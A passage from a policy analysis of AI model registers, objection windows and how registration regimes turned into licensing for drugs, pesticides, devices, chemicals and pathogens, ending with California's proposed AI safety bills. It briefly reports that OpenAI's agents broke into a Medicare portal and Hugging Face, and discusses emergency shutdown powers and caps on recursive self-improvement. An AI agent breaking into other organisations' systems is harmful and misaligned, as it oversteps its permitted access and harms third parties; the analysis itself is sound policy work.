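- a 90-day window would hold 0.082 × 90, or about 7.3.

Google would be ready to release a new model about every 12 days. Under a 90-day window, seven newer models would be waiting by the time the first could be released, and customers would always be using a model several versions old. If six companies worked at this pace, about 15 models would be waiting at any time under a 30-day window, and about 44 under a 90-day window.

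The number of staff the office needs depends on how much work officials do on each model, not on the length of the window. Six companies filing at Google's pace would submit about 180 notices a year. If every review took three specialists 20 working days, the office would need about 49 specialists, each working 220 days a year. The 2024 bill would have let its office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, so the number isn't unreasonable. But Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to find enough people who understand these systems.

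Sorting the notices first would help far more than lengthening the window. If one specialist spent three days on each notice, and the office gave the full 60 days of work only to the 9 percent that looked worrying, it would need about seven specialists. The 9 percent figure is the share of drug trials that the FDA put on hold in the study.

These figures are probably too high, because many new models are small variants or fall below the compute threshold. A rule based on model families might require a new notice for only one release in four. Google would then have an average of 0.6 models under review at any time with a 30-day window, and 1.8 with a 90-day window. But an important model could avoid review if it were classed as a variant. Companies may also file many notices at once before a big conference, and an office staffed for the average month would then have to rush its reviews.

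### How windows fail

The window can grow without a change in the law if officials can restart the clock each time they ask for more data. If an official asks Northlake a new question on day 25 of a 30-day window, three times in a row, the wait becomes 25 + 25 + 25 + 30 = 105 days. Similarly, under the dietary ingredient rules, a company that sends substantial new evidence gets a new filing date, which starts another 75-day wait. In merger cases, companies sometimes restart the clock themselves by withdrawing their papers and filing again. They do this to give officials another 30 days, hoping to avoid a demand for more documents.

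The law can solve this by pausing the waiting period while the developer answers questions, instead of restarting it. If Northlake took five days to answer each of the three questions, the wait would be 45 days. The law could also allow only one round of questions and set an outer limit, such as 60 days, that excludes the time the developer spends on its answers. If that time counted, a developer could use up the limit by replying slowly.

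The opposite failure is a window that closes before anyone has reviewed the filing. The federal government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for a 30-day window to open and close while most of an office was furloughed. The law could pause windows during a shutdown and let a senior official extend a window once, by perhaps 15 days, with a written reason. Neither measure would fix a permanent staff shortage. To reveal such a shortage, the law could require an official to mark each closed window as either "reviewed, no objection" or "not reviewed" and make the office publish the totals. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers.

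Officials also have a motive to object too often. The public will blame them if a model they allowed causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice if a useful model comes out two months late. Some objection periods for drugs and chemicals have turned into approval systems. Requiring officials to give written reasons, set an expiry date for every objection and publish how often they object would make such a change easier to see, though it might not prevent it.

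The most serious weakness of an objection period before release is that it may start too late. The 2024 bill defined deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company, so OpenAI's agents could have broken into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face without an objection period starting. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally.

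Moving the window forward would delay Northlake's own use of the model. Its staff start using the model on 6 July, within a week of the end of training. A 30-day wait from the end of June would keep them from using it until the end of July, in the weeks when they most need to find its faults. They could go on testing it during the wait on computers with no outside connection, and a ten-day window might be enough. But to keep to 6 July, Northlake would have to file on 26 June, before training had finished. Officials would then have few test results and would mostly have to judge the precautions: whether the model can reach the internet, who watches it and who can shut it down.

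Lorica also asks who should decide whether a model is safe enough to help develop its successor. He doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is unconvinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary customers never give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and so may not discover what it would do with them.

Even an early objection period would miss some cases. Staff may use a model before training ends, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, and an agent can cause trouble during a training run, on a date the developer could not have predicted in a notice. To stop that, officials need a power they can use at any time, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, and they need developers to tell them when something goes wrong.

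## How registration became permission in other industries

At least three times, Congress has replaced a set period for regulators to object with a requirement to get a licence: for drugs, medical devices and industrial chemicals. The rules for pesticides and dangerous pathogens began as registration and became much like licensing. The changes took between six and forty years.

| Activity | First rule | If the government did nothing | Later rule | If it does nothing now |
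|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug | 1938: file and wait 60 days | The company could sell | 1962: approval | The company may not sell |
| Selling a pesticide | 1947: register, if necessary "under protest" | The product stayed unregistered, but the maker could insist | 1964: officials may refuse; 1972: they must first rule on environmental harm | The company may not sell |
| Selling a device similar to an existing one | 1976: give 90 days' notice | The company could sell | 1990: an order from the FDA | The company may not sell |
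| Making a new chemical | 1976: give 90 days' notice | The company could start production | 2016: a finding by the EPA | The company may not start |
| Keeping a dangerous pathogen | 1996: register only to send or receive it | The laboratory could keep what it had | 2002: register possession and have staff vetted | The laboratory may not keep it |

### New drugs

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without telling the federal government. Then a manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress was already considering a drug bill, and the deaths convinced it to add a section on new products, according to Smith's *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*.

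Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug on the sixtieth day after filing evidence that it was safe. Officials could postpone that date to at most 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after a hearing. The company had to show that its drug was safe, but if the FDA did not review the file in time, the company could sell the drug however weak its evidence was.

The FDA could extend the deadline by replying that an application was incomplete and so did not count as filed, because the 60 days began only at filing. It did this in 1954 to the makers of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer drug, 40 days after they applied. They later argued in court that their application had taken effect automatically. In its opinion, published by Justia, the court agreed that it would have if it had counted as filed.

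Smith, who ran the FDA's new-drug branch, reported that companies had submitted 10,350 applications by January 1956 and that 7,365 had taken effect. Of the roughly 3,000 others, about 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn another 500, usually after the FDA objected to their evidence of safety. Smith wrote that when an application took effect, the FDA had granted permission to sell the drug. The statute did not require permission, but the staff already saw their work as granting it six years before Congress changed the law.

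In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. The drug would go on sale automatically unless the FDA responded within 60 days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept replying that the data were incomplete, and each new submission gave her another 60 days. At first she was worried about nerve damage. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

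The old law had kept thalidomide off the American market, though this depended on one stubborn reviewer, Kelsey, replying to the manufacturer. The scandal nevertheless led Congress to pass a stricter law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over high prices and drugs that did not work. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, few people in Congress listened until the *Washington Post* reported what Kelsey had done.

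The *Drug Amendments of 1962* forbid companies to sell a new drug without an approval in effect, and require evidence that the drug works. Officials have 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company can no longer sell the drug just because they miss the deadline.

The new tests might not have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who say that laboratories rarely used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the problem, and that a typical application covered too few births to show it. If they are right, thalidomide supports the new requirement for explicit approval more than it supports the new rules on evidence. Kelsey's delay protected Americans because it gave time for evidence to arrive from countries where the drug was already on sale.

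### What the 1962 law did to drug reviews

The average drug review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967, according to *Deadly Overcaution* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against drug regulation. By its figures, the average review already exceeded the 180-day limit before Congress removed it.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) also fell, from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from the earlier period to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall to the new law.

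That conclusion is probably too strong. Gieringer (1985), a critic of the FDA, notes in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that the decline began months before the law took effect and that other countries saw a similar one. Drug companies may also have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had a partial answer, based on a comparison with Britain. In 1960 and 1961, 1.13 times as many new drugs reached the American market as the British one, but from 1966 to 1971 only 0.52 times as many did. A purely worldwide slowdown would have left that ratio about the same, so the law probably caused a good part of the American decline.

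*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that the median review time fell by more than half after 1992, when Congress began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Companies needed approval both before and after the change, so the speed of a licensing system depends heavily on its budget.

### Pesticides

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) required companies to register each pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. Companies filed the label, their claims for the product and, if officials asked, their test results. If officials thought the product broke the law, they told the company what to correct. A company that disagreed could insist on registration, and the department then had to register the product "under protest" and send the company a written warning.

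The Act set no deadline for registering a product, so the department could in principle have kept one off the market by not acting on its application. But it had no power to refuse registration. To remove a harmful pesticide from sale, the government had to seize it or prosecute the seller. The Act did guard against false confidence by barring companies from mentioning registration on the label.

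Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, published in 1962, made pesticides a national issue. In May 1964 Congress passed Public Law 88-305, which ended every registration under protest on the day it took effect. The law required the department to refuse to register a product if the company did not make the corrections, and allowed it to suspend a registration immediately if the public was in imminent danger. Labels could now carry a registration number, because registration now meant that an official had accepted the product.

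The grounds for refusing registration had hardly changed, though. Large (1973), in *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, explains that the law still worked mainly through labels, which could give farmers instructions for spraying a field but could not stop the chemical from drifting into a river. The law also treated regulation as a matter between officials and manufacturers, and gave no one else a way to object.

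Environmental groups asked the Department of Agriculture to cancel every registration of DDT, an insecticide that builds up in wildlife, and to suspend sales in the meantime. The department started to cancel four uses, asked for comments on the rest and did nothing about suspension. When the groups sued, it argued that they had no decision to challenge. In 1970 a federal appeals court disagreed, because doing nothing had the same effect on the groups as a refusal. In a follow-up case, the court held that a substantial question about a pesticide's safety should trigger cancellation proceedings, in which the manufacturer would have to prove that its product was safe. The courts had shifted much of the burden of proof to manufacturers before Congress rewrote the law.

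Congress rewrote the law in October 1972, four months after the EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation, announced a ban on DDT. Under the *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, the agency may register a pesticide only after finding that it will not cause unreasonable harm to the environment. The agency must decide "as expeditiously as possible", but the Act sets no fixed deadline.

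Congress also told the EPA to review every pesticide already on the register within four years. Fisher, Winik and colleagues recount in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (1994) that the agency missed the deadline, Congress dropped it in 1978, and the EPA had made little progress by 1988. Congress then set a new nine-year timetable and raised fees to pay for the work. For at least sixteen years, then, many pesticides stayed on sale because officials had registered them under the easier rules.

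### Medical devices

Congress created the 90-day notice for medical devices in May 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant, had injured thousands of women. The most novel devices needed approval, but a company whose product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it. If the agency did not respond, the company could start selling, though officials might later decide that the product was not equivalent.

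Most new devices reached the market through these notices, and Congress came to doubt that the FDA knew what happened to them afterwards. In 1986 congressional auditors found that less than 1 percent of hospitals' reports of device problems reached the agency. Public anger centred on an artificial heart valve that could break inside the patient. But the FDA had approved that valve after a full review, so a stricter rule for notices would not have kept it off the market.

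After the Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990, a company could no longer sell a device just because the FDA had not responded to its notice within 90 days. The Act kept the 90-day notice, which is still in the statute, but redefined "substantially equivalent" to mean that the FDA had issued an order finding the device equivalent. Review times roughly doubled, from about three months in 1990 to about six in 1993, partly because of the new law and partly because the FDA was becoming more cautious after a series of scandals.

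### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 required companies to notify the EPA 90 days before they started producing a new chemical. The agency could extend this period by up to 90 days. If it took no action before the period ended, the company could start production.

The Act did not require companies to test a chemical before giving notice, and only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety data. The EPA could order tests, but first it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. It also struggled to restrict chemicals already in use, and rarely tried after 1991, when a federal court overturned most of its ban on asbestos, a proven cause of cancer.

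In June 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. If the agency has too little information, it must restrict the chemical or prohibit it until the company supplies more. If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still may not start production.

The rule took effect the day the president signed it and applied even to notices the EPA was already reviewing. By January 2017, about 600 notices were waiting, twice the usual number. Congressional auditors reported in 2023 that, since 2017, the EPA had finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. Late reviews now delay every company in the queue, including those with harmless products, whereas under the old law they would have let unexamined chemicals into production.

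### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post from a laboratory supplier. Congress responded in April 1996 by requiring the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. A laboratory had to register before it could send or receive one, but it did not have to report samples it already had.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, killing five people. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium, because laboratories had to register only if they transferred it. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required them to register possession too. The FBI now checks the background of everyone with access, and McKernon and colleagues note that inspectors also verify what laboratories report about their security.

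Here Congress closed a gap in coverage and added vetting at the same time. The new rules might not have stopped the attack that prompted them, since the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at a US Army laboratory. The rules also slowed legitimate work. Researchers who compared publications with funding found that studies of anthrax and Ebola produced between a fifth and half as many papers per dollar after the change.

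### Food factories and European telecoms

The same Bioterrorism Act created a register of food facilities, whose requirements have stayed light. A factory, warehouse or importer's foreign supplier gives its name, address, contacts and types of food, and can then operate without waiting for a reply.

New food factories in the United States still don't need the FDA's approval to open, even though a deadly outbreak led Congress to tighten the rules. In 2008 and 2009, peanut products contaminated with salmonella made more than 700 Americans ill and killed nine. Congress responded with the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. Factories must now renew their registration every two years and write a plan for preventing contamination. If food from a factory is likely to cause serious illness or death, the FDA can quickly close the factory by suspending its registration,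 which bars it from distributing anything. The agency first did this in November 2012, to a peanut butter maker in New Mexico.

European telecoms went in the opposite direction. A 1997 directive let national governments require individual licences for many telephone and data services. The Authorisation Directive of March 2002 replaced most of these with a general authorisation, which countries had to apply from July 2003. A government may ask a company to notify the regulator, but may not make it wait for a decision. Companies still need individual rights to use some radio frequencies, where two operators on the same channel would interfere with each other.

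The EU had recently opened national telephone monopolies to competition, and slow licensing mainly protected the old monopolies. Regulators could still fine companies that broke the general conditions. A bad telephone company can overcharge people or cut off their service, but officials can usually correct either problem afterwards.

### What separates the two groups

Disasters do not explain well why some registration schemes came to require permission and others did not. The 2016 chemicals law followed decades of complaints rather than one catastrophe, and the peanut outbreak killed more people than the anthrax letters but did not lead to a licence. The laws were also a poor match for the disasters that preceded them. The old rules had kept thalidomide off the market, the heart valve had passed a full review, and the suspected anthrax sender had authorised access. Disasters appear to affect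 when a law passes more than what it contains. Kefauver's bill, for example, was ready before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

Before each of the five upgrades from registration to permission, an agency had already been receiving filings for years. The FDA had received 13,000 drug applications by 1962, according to its *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. An existing agency makes an upgrade easier because Congress only has to change whether a company may proceed when the agency doesn't respond. The agency's staff may also start to act as if companies needed their permission, as the FDA's drug reviewers did in the 1950s and Chinese officials have with generative AI filings. But an existing agency does not make a licence inevitable, since the FDA had also kept a food register for years before the 2011 law.

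Industry's attitude explains more, because companies may accept a licence if it protects them from something they like even less. The main American chemical trade association supported the 2016 law partly because states were writing their own rules and the new law limited their power to do so. The 1972 pesticide law offered manufacturers compensation for stock they could no longer sell, and payment when a competitor relied on their test data. In European telecoms, by contrast, the newcomers wanted licences abolished.

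Agreed tests also matter, mostly because they affect how well a licence works once it exists. By 1962 scientists broadly agreed on how to run a controlled trial of a drug, and the new law included that standard in its definition of evidence. Device reviewers could compare a new product with an old one. The EPA had much less basis for judging chemicals, but Congress still required it to make a finding, which helps explain why most reviews run late. Food factories present a different problem. A factory can pass an inspection in May and have a leaking roof in June, so officials would learn little about its later safety from a single decision before it opens.

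The 1962 law that required approval for each drug also made drug manufacturers register. The 1972 law made pesticide factories register too, and the EPA must register any factory that applies. Both registers have stayed simple for more than half a century, while the products themselves have needed strict licences. Officials seem to need a list of companies mainly to know where to inspect, and a simple register is enough for that. The pathogen laboratories are the exception, perhaps because the danger there depends on who has access to the building.

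### Why the famous cases mislead

These histories cannot show how often registration turns into permission, because people choose them to illustrate that change and rarely write about registers whose function stays the same. The merger waiting period, for example, dates from 1976, the same year as the notices for devices and chemicals, but it still gives the government time to object without requiring its approval.

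Suppose governments created 200 registers and objection windows, and 10 later became licences, a true rate of 5 percent. If historians wrote about all 10 but only one in twenty of the other 190, a reader would find 10 that became licences and about 10 that did not, and would conclude that the chance was about half.

To measure the real rate at which registration and notification laws become permission requirements, someone would have to list every such law a country passed in, say, the 1970s and follow each one to the present. It would also help to count registers separately from objection windows. Of the five cases here that ended in permission requirements, drugs, devices and chemicals began with objection windows, so companies already had to wait and officials had to review their submissions. Only pesticides and pathogens began with registers, and even the pesticide register let officials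 examine a product and put their complaints in writing.

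## Turning an AI register into a licensing regime

A few amendments could turn an AI register into a licensing regime, and each might look like a minor improvement. Suppose Northlake files its entry on 1 August and wants to release its model on 1 September. The table starts with a plain register, adds one rule at a time, and shows what happens at each step if the office never replies.

| Rule added | What it does | If officials never reply |
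|---|---|---|
| Ban on unregistered models | Makes it unlawful to release or use a model without an entry | Northlake may release, because filing creates the entry |
| Conditions on filing | Requires certain contents, such as the results of set tests | Northlake may release if it has met the conditions |
| Power to return a filing | Lets officials send back an incomplete form within five days | Northlake may release |
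| Waiting period | Forbids release for 30 days after filing | Northlake may release on 1 September |
| Safety standard | Lets officials object during the wait if the model falls short | Northlake may release on 1 September |
| Acceptance | Gives an entry legal effect only once an official accepts it | Northlake may not release |
| Power to remove an entry | Lets officials delete an existing entry | Northlake keeps its entry, but after a removal it may need officials to let it back in |

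If a registration takes effect only once the government accepts it, a developer can no longer treat the government's silence as consent. Requiring acceptance can turn a register into a licensing regime even without a safety standard, because a backlog at the registration office would keep models off the market without the office finding anything wrong with them.

### Crossing the line by accident

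The office running a register can make registration depend on its acceptance of a form without asking the legislature. Suppose the register issues the digital certificates that McKernon and colleagues propose, and customers cannot lawfully buy a model without one. If the system issues a certificate as soon as Northlake submits its form, Northlake only has to file. But if a manager decides that staff should look at each form first, customers have to wait until staff have done so. China's filing numbers have much the same effect.

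A filing condition can also depend on someone other than the developer. From January 2027, AI auditors in California must enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before doing any audit that state law requires, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. California has no register of models, but if it created one and required such an audit with each entry, a shortage of enrolled auditors would stop Northlake from completing its form.

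New York's law still counts as a registration duty by this test, because section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, gives officials no express power to reject or remove a statement. Leaving a company off the public list would not make its work unlawful, because the ban depends on whether the company has filed. But the office prescribes the form, so it could treat a statement with a missing answer as unfiled. If its portal confirmed filings only after a review, cautious companies would wait for confirmation.

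The section also sets no grace period for renewal. A company must file a new statement after a material change in the reported facts, such as a new major shareholder, so it could lose its "current" statement as soon as the change occurs. The legislature could fix both problems by providing that a statement takes effect on receipt and that the old one stays current for 30 days after a change.

### Removal from the register

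The 2023 Carnegie proposal did not require acceptance, but it would have made it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and it listed de-registration as the minimum penalty for "inadequate or deceptive" disclosures. Together, these rules would let officials force a model already on sale off the market. If the office deleted Northlake's entry, the company would have to withdraw the model, and any hospital that kept using it would break the law. Northlake, with annual sales of $2 billion, could lose about $165 million in sales in 30 days, compared with $30,000 under New York's daily fine.

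Removal would thus work like revoking a licence, even though nobody had granted one. The word "inadequate" gives officials discretion, although the grounds for removal look narrow. An official who distrusted a model but had no evidence of danger could remove it by deciding that the developer had described its abilities too briefly. Hadfield's later proposal to halt deployment by suspending a registration makes this use of removal explicit.

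The effect of removing a developer from the register depends on how it can get back on. If Northlake can restore its entry by filing a corrected form, removal only enforces the duty to file. If officials have to readmit it, the model stays off the market until they act. Even then, new developers could enter the register freely, as American food factories do even though the FDA can suspend their registrations.

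The US Administrative Procedure Act includes a "registration" in its definition of a licence, alongside permits and other forms of permission. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, it must normally give written notice and a chance to comply. The Act makes an exception where public safety requires it, and that exception could cover many disputes over AI. A registration law should therefore set its own limits. It could punish ordinary mistakes with fines, allow removal from the register only for serious deception, and require a court to confirm any emergency removal within a few days.

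### The foot-in-the-door dispute

McKernon and colleagues deny that the register is a "foot in the door", then list laws it could support, including licences based on a model's abilities, uses or training compute, and limits on who may use the most powerful models. They also describe the register as "primarily intended to support future regulation, rather than as a stand-alone regulation itself".

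The denial and the list are compatible, because McKernon and colleagues want stricter rules only where evidence shows a clear need and would put licensing in a separate law. But they cannot control what later officials count as a clear need. A register would also make licensing easier to introduce, since the government would already have a list of companies, a definition of the models covered and some trained staff. The proposal lists avoiding further regulation as one of developers' reasons not to report.

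Two of the people behind the register proposals have since advised California. Cuéllar co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). The state based its reporting law, SB 53, on that report's recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on a second report, published in November 2026, which recommends much stronger powers.

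A critic could see this as lighter rules leading to stricter ones, but OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems between the two reports, and McKernon and colleagues said that this kind of evidence should come before stricter rules. California also reached this point without a register of models, so opposing registers does not reliably prevent licensing.

### California's November report and December bills

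The November report followed a September order in which Governor Gavin Newsom revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the report's recommendations, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, it could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

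Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, explains. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the main duties:

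- Developers would assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research would have to admit evaluators assigned by the state.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.

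The summary of AB 1 describes no approval before release. A developer would assess its own model and could then go ahead unless the state intervened, so AB 1 adds safety duties and a power to stop a model without creating a licence. It could still work like a licence if the final law forbade large developers to work without an assigned evaluator, because the state could then halt a developer's work by not assigning one. Legislators could prevent this by letting the developer continue until the state assigns an evaluator.

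SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes further. It would require large developers to report every month how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would cap the computing power that companies use to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could also delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

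If the office does nothing in a given quarter, the old cap stays in force, and a company that wants to exceed it must wait for officials to act. SB 27 would therefore work like a licence for computing power above the cap, even if no company had to apply for permission to train a particular model. A fixed delay before internal use would be closer to a waiting period if it ended automatically.

Both bills are only proposals. The legislature takes them up in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

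### The case for the upgrade

Supporters of licensing argue that a register would give officials information about the race between AI companies but would not slow it, because reporting leaves the companies' incentives unchanged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, says companies know of basic safety practices but largely do not follow them because none is willing to fall behind. A company that delays a model alone loses customers to its rivals, but each company would lose fewer if a rule delayed them all.

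Bauer-Kahan's office adds that SB 53 has not even produced the reports. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the law's threshold for reporting to the government. Much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

Mowshowitz supports AB 1 strongly and SB 27 more reluctantly. He writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also notes that individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support both bills, though one at OpenAI had doubts about capping a share of computing power.

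These arguments justify different changes. Weak reporting under SB 53 is a reason to define incidents more clearly, which a reporting law can do. The race between companies is a better argument for common limits, but a government can set limits without approving each model. The only argument that leads directly to requiring permission beforehand is that a single release or training run could do irreversible damage.

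### Why some developers would oppose even a light register

A company may reasonably oppose a cheap register if it expects a costly licence to follow. Suppose a company called Northlake spends $66,000 a year in staff time on registration. A licence requirement would delay its next model by two months, and it would lose a tenth of its sales during the delay, or about $33 million. If the register raised the chance of a licence requirement by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $330,000, five times the yearly cost of registration.

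The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains in *California's AI Contradiction* that Newsom rejected stringent rules in his 2024 veto for lack of evidence, then imposed some by executive order 18 months later without the analysis he had called for. The order concerned government purchasing, but the reversal it describes gives a developer reason to doubt any assurance that a register's requirements will stay light.

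The calculation for Northlake holds only if the register makes a licence more likely. A register might make one less likely by showing that most models cause no trouble, or by leading to a narrow rule before a disaster produces a broad one. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. A legislature would also have to weigh Northlake's $33 million loss against any harm that the delay prevented.

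### Ways to control an upgrade

A law can list the conditions under which officials gain or use a stronger power. SB 27 would require the Office of Emergency Services to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposed a limit. The office would have to explain itself, but it would also judge whether it had met the conditions. A factual trigger, such as two incidents within a year in which a developer's models break into another organisation's systems, would leave less room for argument. The breaches of the Medicare portal and Hugging Face would have met that trigger by July 2026, but not a trigger of 50 deaths.

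A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It suits emergency powers better than the register itself, because years of comparable records are lost when a register expires. However, a deadlocked legislature can let a useful power lapse, or renew a useless one without reviewing it.

Legislators can also require a report before they decide, but this may do little to stop them from acting before it arrives. Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill with a lower compute threshold more than three weeks before the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the scope of SB 53, although the November report probably served much the same purpose as those recommendations.

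The strongest control is to require a new statute for any rule that prevents developers from proceeding without government approval. The law creating the register could let the office add questions to the form but forbid it from making registration conditional on its approval, or on an audit that developers cannot readily obtain. Legislators would then have to vote openly for licensing. The disadvantage is delay. To reduce it, the law could let officials hold back models for up to six months if a specified factual condition were met. This power would end unless the legislature passed a licensing law in that time.

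None of this binds later legislators, who can amend an ordinary statute whenever they have the votes, and state legislators cannot bind Congress. In September, senators were considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan reports that the same draft would override state AI laws. It could therefore replace California's stronger rules with federal ones.
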